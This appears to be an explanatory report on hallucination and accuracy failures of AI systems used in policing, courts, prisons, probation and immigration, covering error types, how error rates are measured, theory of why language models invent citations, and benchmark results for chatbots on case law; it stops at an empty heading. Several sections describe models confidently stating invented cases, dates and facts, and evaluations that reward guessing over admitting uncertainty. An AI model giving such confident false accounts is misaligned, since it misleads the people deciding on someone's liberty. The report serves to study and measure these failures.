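# Hallucination and accuracy failures of AI systems in courts, policing, prisons and immigration: measured error rates and how to test for them

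## How AI output reaches decisions about liberty, and what counts as an error

Police officers, lawyers, court reporters, probation officers and immigration officials use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft, transcribe and summarise documents. Many of these documents help someone else decide whether a person goes to prison, stays there or has to leave the country. AI-written text can include invented cases, quotations or events, and it can leave out important information. Hallucination usually means output stated as fact that is false or that the source it relies on does not support.

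Most of the writing comes from large language models (LLMs), programs trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. An LLM repeats that prediction until it has produced an answer, a draft or a summary. The user directs it with a prompt, which is an instruction, often with a document attached. The output depends partly on chance. Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026) point out in *Responsible AI in criminal justice* that the same input can produce a different output another time, so one good summary is weak evidence that the next will be good.

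Two other kinds of software often work alongside the model. Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns recorded speech into text, which an LLM may then tidy or condense. A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system searches a document collection, then writes its answer from what it found. Calder and colleagues note that RAG lowers the risk of hallucination but doesn't remove it, because both the search and the writing can fail.

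*Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales* (Taka, Sevegnani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between software that analyses material (matching a face, transcribing a recording), software that combines data to predict something (who will reoffend) and software that generates content from a prompt. This report covers generated text, and also transcripts, because LLMs often work from transcripts and repeat their mistakes. It leaves out statistical risk scores and face recognition, which also affect liberty, because they produce a number or a match and need different tests.

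*An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice*, a RAND report (Warren, Ballard and Anderson, 2026), rates report writing, transcription and translation as low to medium risk, largely because the work is administrative. That description is fair, but the rating is less reassuring because the resulting paperwork can inform decisions about liberty.

### One suspect, from arrest to probation

Daniel Reed is an invented suspect whom police arrest after a fight outside a pub. Calder and colleagues divide the system in England and Wales into eight stages: community policing, intelligence, investigation, charge, trial or guilty plea, sentencing, prison and parole, and probation. Reed's case follows these stages from investigation onwards, with bail, appeal and some American examples added.

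A growing number of American police departments are experimenting with software that drafts arrest reports, in some cases from body-camera recordings. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes the police report as generally the only written record of the encounter. The report can influence whether prosecutors charge someone. Officers who testify months or years later typically reread it for the details, so a drafting error can affect the memory of the one person who might have corrected it. In the United States, the report also sets out probable cause, the factual ground that an arrest requires. Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion* takes its title from the law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, who warned in 2025 that AI drafting could replace verified evidence with algorithmic logic in the account of probable cause.

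Detectives then interview Reed, and ASR software may produce the transcript. Kate Haworth told a UK Parliament committee that the police record of an interview in England and Wales goes into the prosecution's case file and then to court, where the prosecutor and a police officer tend to read it aloud, each taking a part. The court starts from the transcript, not the recording. Police also take written statements from victims and witnesses on form MG11. Hertfordshire Constabulary has tried a tool named ADA that drafts these statements from the audio of video calls with victims of domestic abuse, and an Open University evaluation examined it.

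The next decision is whether to charge Reed. Police make it for less serious offences, and the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) makes it for the rest. The CPS applies two tests: the evidence it can use in court must be reliable and strong enough to make a conviction a realistic prospect, and prosecuting must serve the public interest. An LLM could write the MG5, the case summary that police prepare for that decision. Reed's lawyer later reads the prosecution's evidence and advises him whether to plead guilty. The court also makes an early decision on bail, which determines whether Reed waits for his trial at home or in a cell. It has usually heard no witnesses by then, and it relies on the police account and the prosecutor's outline of it.

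If Reed pleads guilty, no trial will test any of this. According to Ministry of Justice figures that Calder and colleagues cite, 73% of magistrates' court cases and 61% of Crown Court cases end in a guilty plea. After a guilty plea, the prosecutor can base what they tell the sentencing court on the case summary.

If the defendant pleads not guilty, more AI-written text may enter the case. ABA Criminal Justice (2026) describes prosecutors using AI to summarise large amounts of digital evidence, and defence lawyers receiving AI-filtered files that they did not help make. Lawyers on both sides file arguments that cite earlier decisions, and courts have known since *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) that some of those decisions may not exist. Judges rely on these filings, and some also have their own AI tools, which recent American guidelines allow them to use for legal research and for drafting routine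 orders.

An appeal depends on the record of the trial. 404 Media's *A Court Reporter Submitted AI-Generated Errors in Official Court Transcript, Judge Says* reports that in July 2026 the Court of Appeals of Indiana reviewed the case of a man who had sold drugs to someone who then died of an overdose. The official transcript attributed the prosecution's closing argument to the trial court and an objection, presumably the defendant's, to the bailiff. The appeal court thought that generative AI "may have assisted". Language Log's *"Generative AI" != speech-to-text, diarization etc* (2026) argues that the errors almost certainly came from ordinary speech-to-text software, whose draft the court reporter failed to correct. The appeal court did not find the errors bad enough to impede its review, according to Simple Justice's *Can AI Be Trusted To Do Anything Right?* (2026).

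A probation officer may write a pre-sentence report that assesses Reed's risk. If the judge sends him to prison, officials may use that assessment again to choose the category of prison. Inside, an adjudicator can add days to his time for an offence against another prisoner, in a hearing with fewer safeguards than a trial. A later parole decision also depends on his risk, and so on what is in his file. After release he meets a probation officer, and AI summaries of such meetings are already routine. *Artificial Intelligence in Probation* (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2026) reports that a government tool called Justice Transcribe summarised more than 800,000 meetings between 7 October 2025 and 2 June 2026. Officers consult such notes when they judge whether someone has kept to the conditions of release, and a breach can mean a return to prison.

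Immigration decisions also rely on written records. An asylum seeker gives their account in an interview, often through an interpreter, and an official decides the claim largely from the transcript. The UK Home Office has tested an LLM that summarises these transcripts for its caseworkers. The applicant, any lawyer and an appeal judge then have to deal with the resulting decision, and a refusal can lead to detention or removal.

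An error at one point in this chain can spread to later ones. Calder and colleagues, who list 17 risks to the progress of a case, describe how an invented detail could pass from a witness statement into the case summary, then into the sentencing hearing, and then into the risk assessments used to decide prison category and parole. They present this as a risk and report no case in which it happened. Every reader along the way could catch the mistake, but automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, makes this less likely.

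### Four kinds of error

Much of the measurement concerns legal citations, which identify a decision and tell the reader where to find it. Any part of a citation can be wrong by itself. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993). The case name identifies the parties. The decision begins on page 762 of volume 997 of F.2d, the second series of the *Federal Reporter* (a "reporter" is a published series of decisions). The reader should find the point in question on page 767, called the pincite. The parenthesis gives the court, a federal appeals court, and the year.

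A *fabrication* is a hallucination in which the cited thing does not exist. Liu and colleagues give the example of a plaintiff without a lawyer who cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which matches no case. Fabrications also occur outside legal citations. One statement that ADA drafted described a woman as being of average height with brown hair, although nobody in the interview had described her. Some fabricated citations combine parts of real ones. A Pennsylvania lawyer's citation paired the name *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with the database number of a different case, *Dolberry v. Jakob*.

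*Misgrounding* means citing a real source for a claim it does not support. Another lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin*, a real Pennsylvania decision, for a rule about what a defamation plaintiff must prove, but the decision contains nothing on that point. Misgrounding is harder to catch than fabrication because a search will find the case, so the checker has to read it to discover the error.

An *omission* leaves out something in the source that would matter to the reader's decision. *Misattribution* assigns one speaker's words to another, as in the Indiana transcript.

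Reed's interview, invented like the man himself, shows all four. It runs to ten lines:

1. Officer Hale asks where Reed was at ten on Friday night.
2. Reed answers that he was outside the Crown with his cousin Mark.
3. Hale asks whether Peter Lunn was there.
4. Reed says that Lunn came over and shoved Mark.
5. Hale asks what Reed did.
6. Reed says that he pushed Lunn away, because Lunn was holding a bottle.
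7. Hale remarks that Reed must have been angry with Lunn.
8. Reed replies that he was frightened.
9. Hale asks whether Lunn fell.
10. Reed says that he did not see, because he was already walking home.

An AI system then produces this summary:

> Reed was outside the Crown on Friday night (line 2). He said he was angry with Lunn (line 7). He pushed Lunn (line 6). Lunn fell to the ground (line 10). A barmaid saw the push.

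The barmaid is a fabrication. The claim that Lunn fell is misgrounded, because line 10 exists but does not say it. The anger is a misattribution, because Hale used the word and Reed rejected it. The omission is the most harmful error, because the missing shove, bottle and fear make up Reed's case for self-defence. A prosecutor who read only the summary would see an angry man, a push and an eyewitness.

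### Why "the error rate" has no single meaning

The error rate of that summary depends on what is counted. Three of its five statements are wrong, a rate of 60%. Four of the statements cite a line, and two of those citations do not support what the summary claims, a rate of 50%. Counted by document, one summary out of one is faulty, a rate of 100%. None of these figures includes the omission, because each is based only on what the system wrote. To measure omissions, someone has to list what mattered in the interview and then look for it in the summary.

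The gap between the error rate per citation and the error rate per document grows with the number of citations. In tests of ChatGPT models released up to late 2025, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 hallucinated 6.57% of the case citations it put into legal documents. If each citation is hallucinated with probability *p*, independently of the others, a document with *n* citations contains at least one hallucinated citation with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 6.57%, a document with ten citations has a 49% chance of being faulty, and one with twenty has a 74% chance. Liu and colleagues also found that newer models cite more cases per document, which can outweigh a lower error rate per citation. If a model's error rate fell from 5% to 3% per citation but it cited fifteen cases instead of five, its share of faulty documents would rise from 23% to 37%.

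Real errors tend to cluster in the same documents, which lowers the share of documents that contain any. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examined 100 fabricated citations in papers from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and found them spread across 53 papers, with 13 in one paper. Converting an error rate into a share of faulty documents therefore requires knowing how the errors are distributed.

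The 6.57% figure is also out of date. *NitiBench+* (November 2026), which tested 33 models on Thai law and also counted errors per citation, finds that the best models, working from memory alone, almost never cite a law or section that does not exist. One smaller model, GLM 5.3 Flash, still invented 14.9% of its citations, so an error rate applies only to the system tested, on that test and at that date.

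Studies that count errors per answer report very different rates. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an earlier evaluation in which commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. This doesn't show that a free chatbot with a rate of 6.57% is more accurate than paid products, because the 6.57% is a share of citations, not queries. Liu and colleagues also counted only citations that match no real case or carry the wrong case's name, so their figure leaves out misgrounding.

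The error rate also depends on whether the total includes abstentions, where a system declines to answer or says that it does not know. If a tool is asked 100 questions, declines 40 and gets six wrong, its error rate is 6% per question and 10% per answer given.

A measured error rate also depends on the checker, human or software, that counts the errors. Its recall is the share of real errors that it finds, and its precision is the share of its warnings that are real errors. When errors are rare, false alarms can outnumber them. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the references in a set of survey articles about LLMs were fabricated. A second count, from the articles' source files, found about 0.14%, because the original method had extracted and classified the references badly. At the lower rate, 14 of every 10,000 references are fabricated.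 A checker that found all 14 but also wrongly flagged 1% of the genuine references would raise about 100 false alarms, so its precision would be roughly 12% and it would overstate the number of fabricated references eightfold.

Even a well-measured AI error rate needs to be compared with a human baseline, the error rate of people doing the same task without the AI system, measured the same way. People also omit things from witness statements, and Liu and colleagues found more than ten citation slips by human authors in federal appeal briefs filed before 2022.

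Error rates also don't measure how serious the errors are. The word error rate, the standard measure for transcripts, is the number of words the software replaced, dropped or inserted, divided by the number of words spoken, so every word counts equally. *Automatic transcription in policing contexts*, a study of 13 men from Bradford and Leicester speaking Punjabi English, sorts errors into these three types, then examines the replaced words more closely because its focus is the effect such errors would have in forensic use.

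In the Michigan case *U.S. v. Smith*, decided in June 2026, an AI-generated transcript of a police interview quoted the suspect as telling detectives "But I need to have an attorney here". On the recording he asks "Do I need to have an attorney here?", according to eDiscovery Today's *AI-Generated Transcript Mistake Doesn't Impact Court Ruling* (2026). That one wrong word would be an error rate of 0.02% in a transcript of 5,000 words. American police must stop questioning a suspect who clearly asks for a lawyer, but not one who only asks whether he needs one. The judge listened to the audio, found that Smith had made no clear request, and let the prosecution use his statements.

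## Why language models invent sources

### How a model writes a citation that matches no case

An LLM writes a legal citation the same way it writes anything else, by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next and picks one of the more likely ones. It learns these probabilities in the first stage of training, called pretraining.

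Much of the citation from the previous section, *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993), follows rules that a model can learn from examples, such as the order of the parts. Some parts also constrain others. Volume 997 of F.2d contains decisions from 1993, so a model can learn to write a year that fits the volume.

The starting page follows no such rule. *Aves* begins on page 762 because of the length of the decisions printed before it, so the number can't be worked out from the parties' names or the subject of their dispute. A model can reproduce the number if it has stored the link between this case and page 762. Otherwise it will still write a number, because in its training data a number always comes next. If it gives 900 pages a probability of 0.1% each, it will write one of them 90% of the time, and that page will almost certainly be wrong.

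The names and the volume can go wrong in the same way. A question about prison law makes the model likely to produce a prisoner's surname, "v." and an official's surname, whether or not those two people ever faced each other in court. The citation can then have the right form but match no case. The model is also unlikely to stop halfway through and admit that it doesn't know. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that a sentence ending in an admission of ignorance is improbable if the training data contains no such retractions.

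Kalai and Vempala argue that writing one token at a time isn't the statistical cause of invented sources, even though it can lead a model to produce a case name before it has a page number to go with it. The probability of any text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. A model that chose whole citations at once would therefore have the same probabilities to learn and the same gaps in its data, although the limits of real software may make writing in sequence harder.

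### The link between generating and classifying

Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated language model must hallucinate at a certain rate, even if its training data contains no errors. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match real frequencies. For example, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. For a text generator, the facts to which it gives a particular probability must make up about that share of real text. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration because it rewards accurate prediction.

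Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that receive prompts and can abstain. The researchers, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, compared writing a valid statement with the apparently easier job of recognising one. Their recognition test mixes true statements from the training data with an equal share of false ones picked at random. The model serves as the judge: a statement passes if the model's probability of writing it is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. With |V| for the number of valid statements, the result is:

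error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between how often the model writes statements above the 1/|E| cut-off and how often such statements occur in real text. When δ and |V|/|E| are both tiny, a model that misjudges 10% of the statements must make errors in at least about 20% of what it writes.

The factor of two comes from the two ways the model can misjudge a statement. A false statement that the model accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as large. When the model rejects a true statement, it gives that statement too little probability. A calibrated model still produces low-probability statements about as often as real text does. There are too few true ones to fill that share, so false ones make up the rest.

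### Facts that appear only once

Some facts, such as birthdays and page numbers, are arbitrary. No pattern in the data predicts them, so a model has no basis for choosing the right page for a case it has never seen. For these facts, the theory gives a simpler bound, based on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a tenth of the observations in a large sample are of things seen only once, then about a tenth of future observations will be of things that weren't in the sample.

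To illustrate the size of the effect with invented counts, suppose the training data states the citation of a court decision 100 million times.

| Decisions | Mentions of each | Total mentions |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1,600 | 80 million |
| 2 million | 5 | 10 million |
| 10 million | 1 | 10 million |

The decisions mentioned once account for 10 million of the 100 million mentions, so the singleton rate *sr* is 10%. The bound in Kalai and colleagues is:

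error rate ≥ *sr* − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *N* is the number of mentions, and |E| is now the number of wrong answers available for each question. If a decision could plausibly have any of a million volume and page combinations, the second term is negligible. The third term is about 1.5 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated model (δ = 0) would then give a false citation at least 8.5% of the time. A companion result shows that some calibrated model can keep the rate to about 10.1%. Each result holds with a probability of at least 99%.

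Both figures rest on the strong assumptions that the training data is free of errors, that each citation has a single correct form drawn at random from the possible ones, and that people ask about decisions in proportion to how often they appear in the training data. A lawyer who asks mostly about obscure rulings would see more errors, because 10 million of the roughly 12 million decisions in the example appear only once.

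The theory also has an unusual definition of a fact. *Innovation* (2026), which works within Kalai and Vempala's framework, explains that a statement counts as a fact if it can occur in the source of the training data. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something absent from Wikipedia, even if it is true.

The bound doesn't explain well why models invent case citations, the problem that made hallucination notorious among lawyers. Kalai and Vempala observed that published works are usually mentioned in several places, because authors and indexes publicise them, so they saw no statistical need for a model to invent references. Many court decisions are also mentioned repeatedly, because later decisions cite them. If each of the 10 million obscure decisions in the example had two mentions instead of one, the singleton rate would drop to zero and the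 bound would no longer imply a minimum rate of hallucination.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, suggests that poor models may be to blame instead. A neural network stores citations in the same parameters as grammar, arithmetic and everything else, and does so less reliably than a database would. A model that can't tell real citations from false ones will still tend to write false ones, whatever the reason it can't tell them apart. But this explanation makes invented cases look more like an engineering weakness than a mathematical necessity, and it fits the obvious remedy of looking the citation up.

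### Why guessing pays

After pretraining, developers post-train the model to follow instructions and give useful answers. Post-training reduces hallucinations and usually makes the model less calibrated, so the bounds above no longer imply a minimum error rate. But post-trained models still guess. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

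They argue that this happens because developers compare models on tests that reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". If a model's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing does better on average whenever *p* is above zero. Of ten widely used tests that the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave partial credit.

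A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*. The average score from answering is then:

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen level of confidence *t*, set *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*) and solve for *L*:

*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

A wrong answer loses 1 point when *t* = 0.5 and 9 points when *t* = 0.9. A model that is 80% sure of a citation would gain an average of 0.6 points by giving it under the first rule but lose an average of 1 point under the second, so it should abstain under the second. Legal work might justify a still higher threshold, such as *t* = 0.99, where the penalty is 99 points and answering is worthwhile only above 99% confidence.

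Exam boards have penalized wrong answers for decades. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself, so that a model can adjust how readily it answers. In a 2026 paper, they tested this on four leading models of late 2025, using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They also added a simple safeguard, in which the model answered each question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed.

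The table gives results for the ordinary version of the test, with no stated penalty for wrong answers. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores with and without a 1-point penalty.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
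| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard cut GPT-5's wrong answers by about two thirds, but it also lowered the share of right answers by seven percentage points, so a developer who looked only at that share would reject it. When the questions stated the penalty for a wrong answer, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, even though the questions stated the penalty, so they would have done better by never answering.

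These measurements are out of date because newer models have replaced all four, and SimpleQA doesn't ask for case citations. They show that right-or-wrong scoring can make a safer system look worse, but not how much of today's hallucination comes from such scoring, because nobody in the experiment trained a model under different rules. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations, but most encourage guessing.

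### How a model recognises a name, and how that goes wrong

To abstain at the right moments, a model needs some internal way to distinguish what it can recall from what it can't. Researchers have found signals inside models that partly do this. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked small open models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled an entity "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right, and "unknown" if it got every fact wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate signals, to look for signals that distinguished the two groups.

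Across all four types, some signals were active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones. One of the "unknown" signals responded to the misspelled name "Michael Joordan", while its "known" counterpart responded to "Michael Jordan".

To test whether these signals affect behaviour, the researchers changed their strength while the model was answering. Strengthening the "unknown" signal made Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and also made it decline to answer about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" signal made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a fictional player, when it would otherwise have declined. The effects were weaker in the two larger models they tested.

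In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024. They traced how the model's internal signals, called features, influence one another and the output. In conversations with a user, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default. When a name is familiar to the model, "known entity" features suppress them and the model answers. Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, it answered "Basketball". Asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it responded with an apology and a statement that it could not find a definite record. When the researchers artificially activated the "known entity" features for Batkin, the model named a sport seemingly at random.

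The mechanism can misfire when the model recognises a name but does not know the answer. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a real and famous paper that he did not write. His name had apparently activated some of the "known" features, which weakened the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the "known" features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

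The same failure could plausibly occur with legal questions, though neither group tested case citations. A model might recognise a famous judge or a much-cited statute and then supply a decision it can't recall. Lindsey and colleagues caution that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that some of their interventions failed. For example, activating the "unknown name" features did not stop the model from answering about Michael Jordan.

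More recent work suggests that recognising a problem may not be enough to stop a model from answering. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten open models, all much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Before a model wrote its first word, they compared its strongest preference for a word that begins an answer with its strongest for one that begins an abstention. The stronger of the two matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

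The difference was usually smaller for unanswerable questions, so the models had some information about which questions they couldn't answer. Even so, they leaned towards answering an average of 27% of the unanswerable ones (range 11% to 41%). Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision whether to answer to typically about 5% of a model's components. The components that favour answering tend to act early, while those that favour abstaining act later and often too weakly to reverse the decision.

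This means that a model may not need more knowledge to abstain more sensibly. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small add-on program to read the activity of these components and decide whether the model should answer. It made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own preference did, and it reduced unnecessary abstentions by a factor of 2.5. The gains carried over to tests they had not trained it on and to models of up to 35 billion parameters.

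### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Language models don't all have to hallucinate, although the title of Kalai and Vempala's paper has encouraged that belief. They reject that reading in the paper itself. Their bound on hallucination applies to calibrated models, which in practice means models fresh from pretraining, and developers don't have to deploy a model in that state. Kalai and colleagues also give a counterexample. A program that has a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate, though it would be of little use for drafting a brief.

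Other impossibility results concern perfection, which is a stricter standard than a low error rate. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies an abstract learner that sees valid examples of an unknown language and has to produce new ones. For some collections of languages, no method can guarantee that errors will ever stop, but for some of those collections, a method exists whose errors continue forever while their share of the output approaches zero. So a proof that a system can't be flawless doesn't show how often it will fail, which is what matters to a court.

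The argument that hallucination is inevitable is even weaker when the model is given the source, as when software summarises a police interview. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for hallucination there, because a checker could compare the output with the source and remove anything the source doesn't support. Someone would still have to supply that checker, and comparing a summary with a long interview is much harder than looking up a case name.

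Search helps with citations too, but it doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that their argument about scoring applies equally to models with search. When a search finds nothing useful, right-or-wrong grading still favours giving an answer over admitting failure, and legal products that retrieve documents first still make errors. Some questions also have no findable answer. The 2026 paper opens with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek each giving a wrong expansion of the abbreviation PGGB in November 2025, when they could have asked for context. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026) records a March 2026 lecture at MIT in which Kalai showed an older Claude model's attempts at the same question. They included the name of a real energy company, whose initials don't match, and a "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau" that doesn't exist.

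A missing document can also lead a model to make up an answer. In one of their three tests, Nguyen and colleagues ask questions that require several documents, then remove one of the documents needed. The correct response is that the information is insufficient. A lawyer who uploads a case file without one of the witness statements depends on the model to respond that way.

Material can also go missing during a long task, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When it reaches that limit, some systems replace the earlier text with a summary. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, the launch page for a model released in September 2026, acknowledges that each summary can leave out details, such as why an attempted software fix failed. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the model can now keep separate notes to preserve those details.

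## Chatbots tested on case law, from 2023 to now

When *Mata v. Avianca* made invented cases notorious in 2023, the evidence about chatbots and case law was anecdotal. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) provided the first systematic figures. The study tested four models of the time on more than 800,000 questions about American federal court decisions: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. These models and their error rates are long out of date, but the study is still useful for showing which cases models get wrong and how much the error rate depends on the question.

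### The 2023 models and randomly chosen cases

The researchers drew 5,000 decisions from each level of the federal courts: the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals and the district courts, which hold trials. They then wrote fourteen kinds of question. The easiest covered whether a case exists, which court decided it, its citation and who wrote the opinion. Harder ones required quoting the opinion or identifying whether the court affirmed or reversed the decision below. The hardest covered substance, such as the facts, the holding (the legal rule the case stands for) and whether two decisions agree.

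For nine of the fourteen tasks, databases of court records contained the answer. For the other five, the researchers asked the model the same question twice, at a setting that lets its answers vary, and had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers contradicted each other. If they did, at least one had to be a hallucination. This method misses cases where the model gives the same wrong answer twice, so the rates for these five tasks are minimums.

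The true hallucination rate can be much higher than the minimum. Liu and colleagues later took 300 of the models' statements of what a case held and checked them by hand in Westlaw, a subscription database of case law. Of these, 115 had passed the contradiction test but only 42 passed the hand check, even though they had favoured answers that seemed sound when choosing the sample.

On the nine questions with known answers, taken together, GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%. The Hill reported 69% for GPT-3.5 and 72% for PaLM 2. These averages combine very different questions, as some of GPT-4's results show:

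| Question | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | 18% | 13% | 5% |
| Which court decided it? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| What is its citation? | 69% | 47% | 27% |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| What did it hold? (minimum) | 60% | 83% | 77% |

Identifying which court decided a case was easy for Supreme Court cases because their citations refer to the *U.S. Reports*, which contains only that court's decisions. The *Federal Reporter* covers 13 courts and the *Federal Supplement* 94, so their citations help much less. GPT-4 made more citation errors for Supreme Court cases than for lower-court cases. Across all the models and checkable questions, though, errors were least common for the Supreme Court and most common for the district courts, where most federal cases begin.

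Among Supreme Court decisions, too, errors fell sharply for roughly the most prominent tenth, and they were most common for the oldest and newest cases. This fits the previous section's account that a model most reliably reproduces what its training data repeats most often. When asked who wrote an opinion, Llama 2 named Justice Story far too often, and PaLM 2 overused Justice McLean's name.

The form of the prompt could greatly change the hallucination rate. When asked for a quotation from a court of appeals decision, GPT-4 hallucinated 0.1% of the time if the prompt contained only the question, and 64% of the time if it also contained sample answers. Dahl and colleagues counted refusals as non-hallucinations, so the most likely explanation is that GPT-4 mostly declined to quote until the samples showed it what a quotation should look like.

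The researchers also asked questions with a mistake built in, of the kind a prisoner or anyone else without legal training could easily make. They asked about a judge's dissent in a case where that judge had not dissented, or when the Supreme Court had overruled a decision that it had never overruled. GPT-4 described the imaginary dissent in 69% of Supreme Court cases and 84% of appeals cases, and it gave a year for the imaginary overruling 53% of the time. Llama 2 almost never accepted the mistake, but often because it wrongly replied that the case or the judge did not exist.

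Asking a model the same question again gave limited protection against errors. The researchers estimated a model's confidence by asking it the same question ten more times and counting how many answers matched the original. GPT-4's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points, compared with about 6 for PaLM 2, and the models tended to be overconfident. GPT-4 made the fewest mistakes of the four but tended to repeat them, so a user who checked an answer by asking again could be falsely reassured.

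### Eight ChatGPT models drafting court papers

False citations usually reach a court when someone asks a chatbot to draft a document and the chatbot supplies the cases. To test this, Liu and colleagues collected court filings that contained AI-generated hallucinations and worked backwards to prompts that could have produced them. One of the 92 prompts is a request for an objection to a magistrate judge's recommendation that a woman be required to pay the filing fee for her lawsuit. It includes her household finances and an instruction to cite relevant cases.

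The researchers gave the prompts to eight OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, which date from late 2023 to late 2025. Each had been the default model in the free version of ChatGPT, so these are the models that a litigant without a lawyer would probably have used. They produced over 8,000 case citations. Liu and colleagues checked all of them, using Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database run by a nonprofit. They rejected *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, 995 F.2d 348, for example, because that volume and page belong to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

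About 25% of GPT-3.5's citations were false. The rate was 1.23% for the best release of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, but 6.57% for GPT-5.1. If that GPT-4o release and GPT-5.1 were equally accurate, a difference that large would arise by chance about once in 1,000 repetitions of the experiment.

The blog post *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* concludes that hallucination rates in free and low-cost models are "likely not improving" in legal work. Its data support that for the period after mid-2024, but over the whole period the rate fell by about three quarters. All eight models came from one company's free service, so the trend may not hold for paid models. The prompts may also be harder than average, because each came from a filing in which an AI system had already failed.

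The newer models cited more cases per document, and the cases were less famous. Half of the cases that GPT-3.5 cited had been cited more than 500 times in later decisions. For one GPT-4o release, the median was 105. This makes GPT-4o's low error rate more impressive, because landmark cases are easier to cite correctly. Less famous cases also take longer to check, because a judge or opposing lawyer is less likely to recognise them.

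Liu and colleagues do not state whether the models could search the web while drafting. That is a serious gap, because looking up a citation is a different task from recalling one. Their count is also a lower bound, because it leaves out misgrounding, wrong page references and altered quotations.

### Why GPT-3.5 has two such different rates

Both studies tested GPT-3.5. The first version of *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) gives its hallucination rate as 69%, while Liu and colleagues found about 25%. The two experiments measured different things, so the 44-point difference does not measure improvement in the model.

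Dahl and colleagues chose the cases at random, so most were obscure. Liu and colleagues let the model choose, and GPT-3.5 mostly chose landmarks. The effect is visible even on the earlier study's most similar question, which gave the model a case name and asked for the citation. Without sample answers in the prompt, GPT-3.5 got the citation wrong 68% to 75% of the time, depending on the level of court.

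The rates also measure different things. The 69% is a share of answers, including answers about who wrote an opinion or whether the court affirmed, and refusals count in the model's favour. The 25% is a share of the citations the model wrote, so a document with no citations does not affect it. Comparing GPT-4's 58% with GPT-5.1's 6.57% therefore does not show that chatbots became nine times more accurate.

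### From false citations to faulty briefs

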